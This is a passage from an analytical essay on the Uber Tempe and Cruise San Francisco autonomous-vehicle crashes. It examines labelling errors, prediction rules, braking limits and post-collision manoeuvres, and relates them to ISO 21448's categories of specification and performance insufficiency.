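
A correct label that lasted might have been enough if it had come early. In the log, the software made a prediction from movement 0.3 seconds after the label changed to "vehicle", and 0.1 seconds after it changed to "bicycle". The car also needed time to brake. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and let it build up by no more than 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. From 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph, the car would have needed

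(20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ / 6) + (20 − 4.9)² / (2 × 7) ≈ 42 metres

to stop, which means starting to brake a little over two seconds before impact. Slightly later might have been enough, since a slower car gives a pedestrian more time to walk clear. If the label had been "pedestrian" from 5.2 seconds onwards, the software would have had almost three seconds to spare, provided that it did predict a crossing. The NTSB says only that it might have.

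The log also shows that the software could recognize the danger without the right label. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it labeled the woman a "bicycle" but predicted that she would be in front of the car. By then it was too late to avoid the collision with the braking that Uber allowed.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal, and to remove the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the accident, a later version of the software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path and braked in time. Because both the labelling and the rules had improved, the simulation can't show which improvement was necessary. A replacement test that corrects the detector and the planner together has the same limitation.

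In another simulation, the car avoided most of the collisions without Uber's labels or rules. Volvo, which made the car, had equipped it with an emergency braking system that was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated this system's response to 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

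### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

After the San Francisco accident, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published the law firm's report with Exponent's analysis, which relied on data from Cruise, as an appendix. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) notes that the published analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines the timelines from both documents and is more critical of the car's design.

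A human-driven Nissan hit the pedestrian first and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car began to brake about a quarter of a second before it reached her, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with a front wheel. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the first contact. Less than a tenth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

How the car stopped after a collision depended on the kind of object it had hit and where on the car the impact had occurred. The software classified objects as either vulnerable road users (people outside vehicles) or motor vehicles and other large objects, and it treated any object it could not classify as a vulnerable road user. The car recognized the woman only intermittently after the Nissan hit her, but Exponent concludes that this did not contribute to the dragging, because the car responded to unknown objects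 and pedestrians in the same way.

The software wrongly classified a frontal collision as a side impact. It classified impacts as front, rear, left or right, using the object's tracked position just before contact. By then most of the woman was hidden from the lidar, the laser sensors that the collision system relied on for tracking. Only her raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane, so the tracking data placed her beside the car.

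If the car had classified the collision as frontal, it would have made an emergency stop. Because it classified the collision as a side impact, it made a milder response that Cruise called an outermost lane stop, in which the car moves out of active traffic before it parks. This is sensible after a minor side impact, since a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash and a person beside the car is not in front of its wheels. It did not suit this accident, because a person was under the car and any movement could injure her further.

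Once the car had hit her, its software had no lasting record of a person underneath. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. When her body resisted the car's motion, a wheel slipped. The software stopped the car because of the resulting mismatch in wheel rotation, which it treated as a problem with the car's own movement. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

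A second wrong label contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, which met the location requirement for the manoeuvre, but the software did not accept the position because the edge of the lane was mislabelled in the car's stored map. Exponent calls the side classification the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Based on its description, correcting either error would probably have kept the car still. If so, a replacement test would have yielded two sufficient corrections, and choosing one as the root cause would require a further rule.

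Koopman puts more weight on the decision to move at all. The software had just tracked a pedestrian until another vehicle hit her, and had then lost track of her. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again, and that any such system has to cope with errors in its map. The staff connected to the car's video within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

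Before any of these labels went wrong, the car had also failed to anticipate a collision between the Nissan and the woman. As the Nissan approached her, the Cruise software classified and tracked both correctly, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. It checked whether either would enter the car's path, but not whether they would hit each other. Exponent counts the car's failure to anticipate that the woman might enter its lane as a contributing factor in the first impact.

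Exponent's account of whether the car could have avoided that impact is hard to follow. Exponent says the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman, 2.9 seconds before the car did. But Exponent also calculates that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision. Koopman relies on that calculation and concludes that the car had time to stop.

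### Specification and performance in ISO 21448

The Uber car reported no sensor or system failures, and Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the Cruise accident. These cases resemble the invented robot that often fetched the wrong object even though both its modules performed as their makers promised. Car engineers have a separate standard for such hazards, ISO 21448. According to BSI, the British standards body, it covers dangerous behaviour that comes from a system's performance limits or its intended function, while ISO 26262 covers system failures.

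ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) calls the causes of these hazards functional insufficiencies and distinguishes two kinds. An insufficiency of specification means, roughly, that the designers' requirements do not adequately cover a situation the car will meet. It can concern the whole vehicle or one of its electronic components. A performance insufficiency means a component is not capable enough for the situation. The software company itemis gives the example of a camera that fails to detect an obstacle when the sun is low.

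The standard appeared four years after the Tempe crash, and its categories fit both accidents only with some interpretation:

| Accident | Insufficient specification | Insufficient performance |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Pedestrians had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. A new label removed the tracking history from the prediction. The car did not brake hard if it could only soften a crash. | The perception system kept changing the woman's label and never arrived at "pedestrian". |
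| Cruise | The software did not consider collisions between other road users. It let the car move after a side impact without confirming where the person was. | Tracking placed the woman beside the car. The software detected her legs but did not classify them. |

Both accidents therefore involved both kinds of insufficiency. The two columns do not correspond exactly to a planner and a detector. For example, the rule about tracking history specifies how to use evidence about an object, and engineers could have put it in either module.

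The label "bicycle" is harder to classify as one kind of error, because the woman was pushing a bicycle and the label was true of part of what the sensors detected. If Uber's annotation standard said that a person on foot with a bicycle is a pedestrian, the perception system performed badly. If the standard didn't say how to label such a person, the specification was insufficient. Either way, the software used the label to predict that she would travel along the lane, which is reasonable for someone riding a bicycle but not for someone pushing one across the road. The tea robot had a similar problem with "cup", a label that was correct for the detector's makers but too broad for the planner's makers.

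The mislabelled lane edge does not fit either category well. If Cruise's map was meant to show where the lane ended and showed it wrongly, the map did not meet its specification, which is closer to an ordinary fault, although Exponent reported no software faults.

### What each reading explains

The modular reading explains well how the investigators worked. They read what one part of the software had passed to another, compared it with what was on the road and found where the two differed. Exponent could rule out a plausible cause, the intermittent "pedestrian" label, because the part of the software that chose the stopping manoeuvre did not depend on it. Someone watching a video of the accident could not have ruled it out. In the four-cell table of labels and choices, the dragging belongs with the perceptual errors, since the label was wrong and the manoeuvre was right for that label.

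Cruise applied the same reasoning to its repair. It recalled its software in November 2023. The recall covered 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Cruise said that its collision detection subsystem could make a car pull over when it should stay still. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, the company named that subsystem as the component involved, but the field for describing the cause contains only "NR".

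The modular reading fits the Tempe accident less well. It assumes that the rest of the system would have acted properly on a correct label, as the kitchen planner would, and the NTSB's account gives reasons to doubt this. The log shows that the labels were wrong, but not whether the path predictor would have handled a pedestrian there correctly. The investigators had to read the design rules as well as the log to find that out.

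The opposing reading is that those rules made a classification error an error in the plan as well. In Uber's software, the label "vehicle" worked much like a prediction that the object would stay in its lane, and "other" like a prediction that it would stay where it was. In Cruise's, "side impact" worked like a judgment that it was safe to move out of traffic. This reading explains why switching between two wrong labels could do harm in Tempe, because each switch made the software ignore evidence that the woman was crossing. It also explains why Uber's repairs included weakening the link between an object's label and its predicted path, as well as improving the labelling.

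Treating the label as settled made both designs more dangerous. The Uber software started over with each new label, and the Cruise car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping. A planner that used labels as evidence would slow down when the label kept changing, since that suggests uncertainty, and would wait after a collision until it had located the person.

The opposing reading does not show that either car had the wrong goal. The goals that Uber's software assigned to vehicles and bicycles were predictions about other road users, not the car's own aims. Wrongly predicting that a woman will stay in the next lane is a mistake about the world, even if the prediction comes from a rule attached to a label. The Cruise car more closely resembles the kitchen robot, because the label determined what it tried to do next. It was competently moving out of traffic when its designers would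 have wanted it to stay still. But the software selected that aim because it had the woman's position wrong, and according to Exponent, it would have made an emergency stop if it had classified the impact as frontal.
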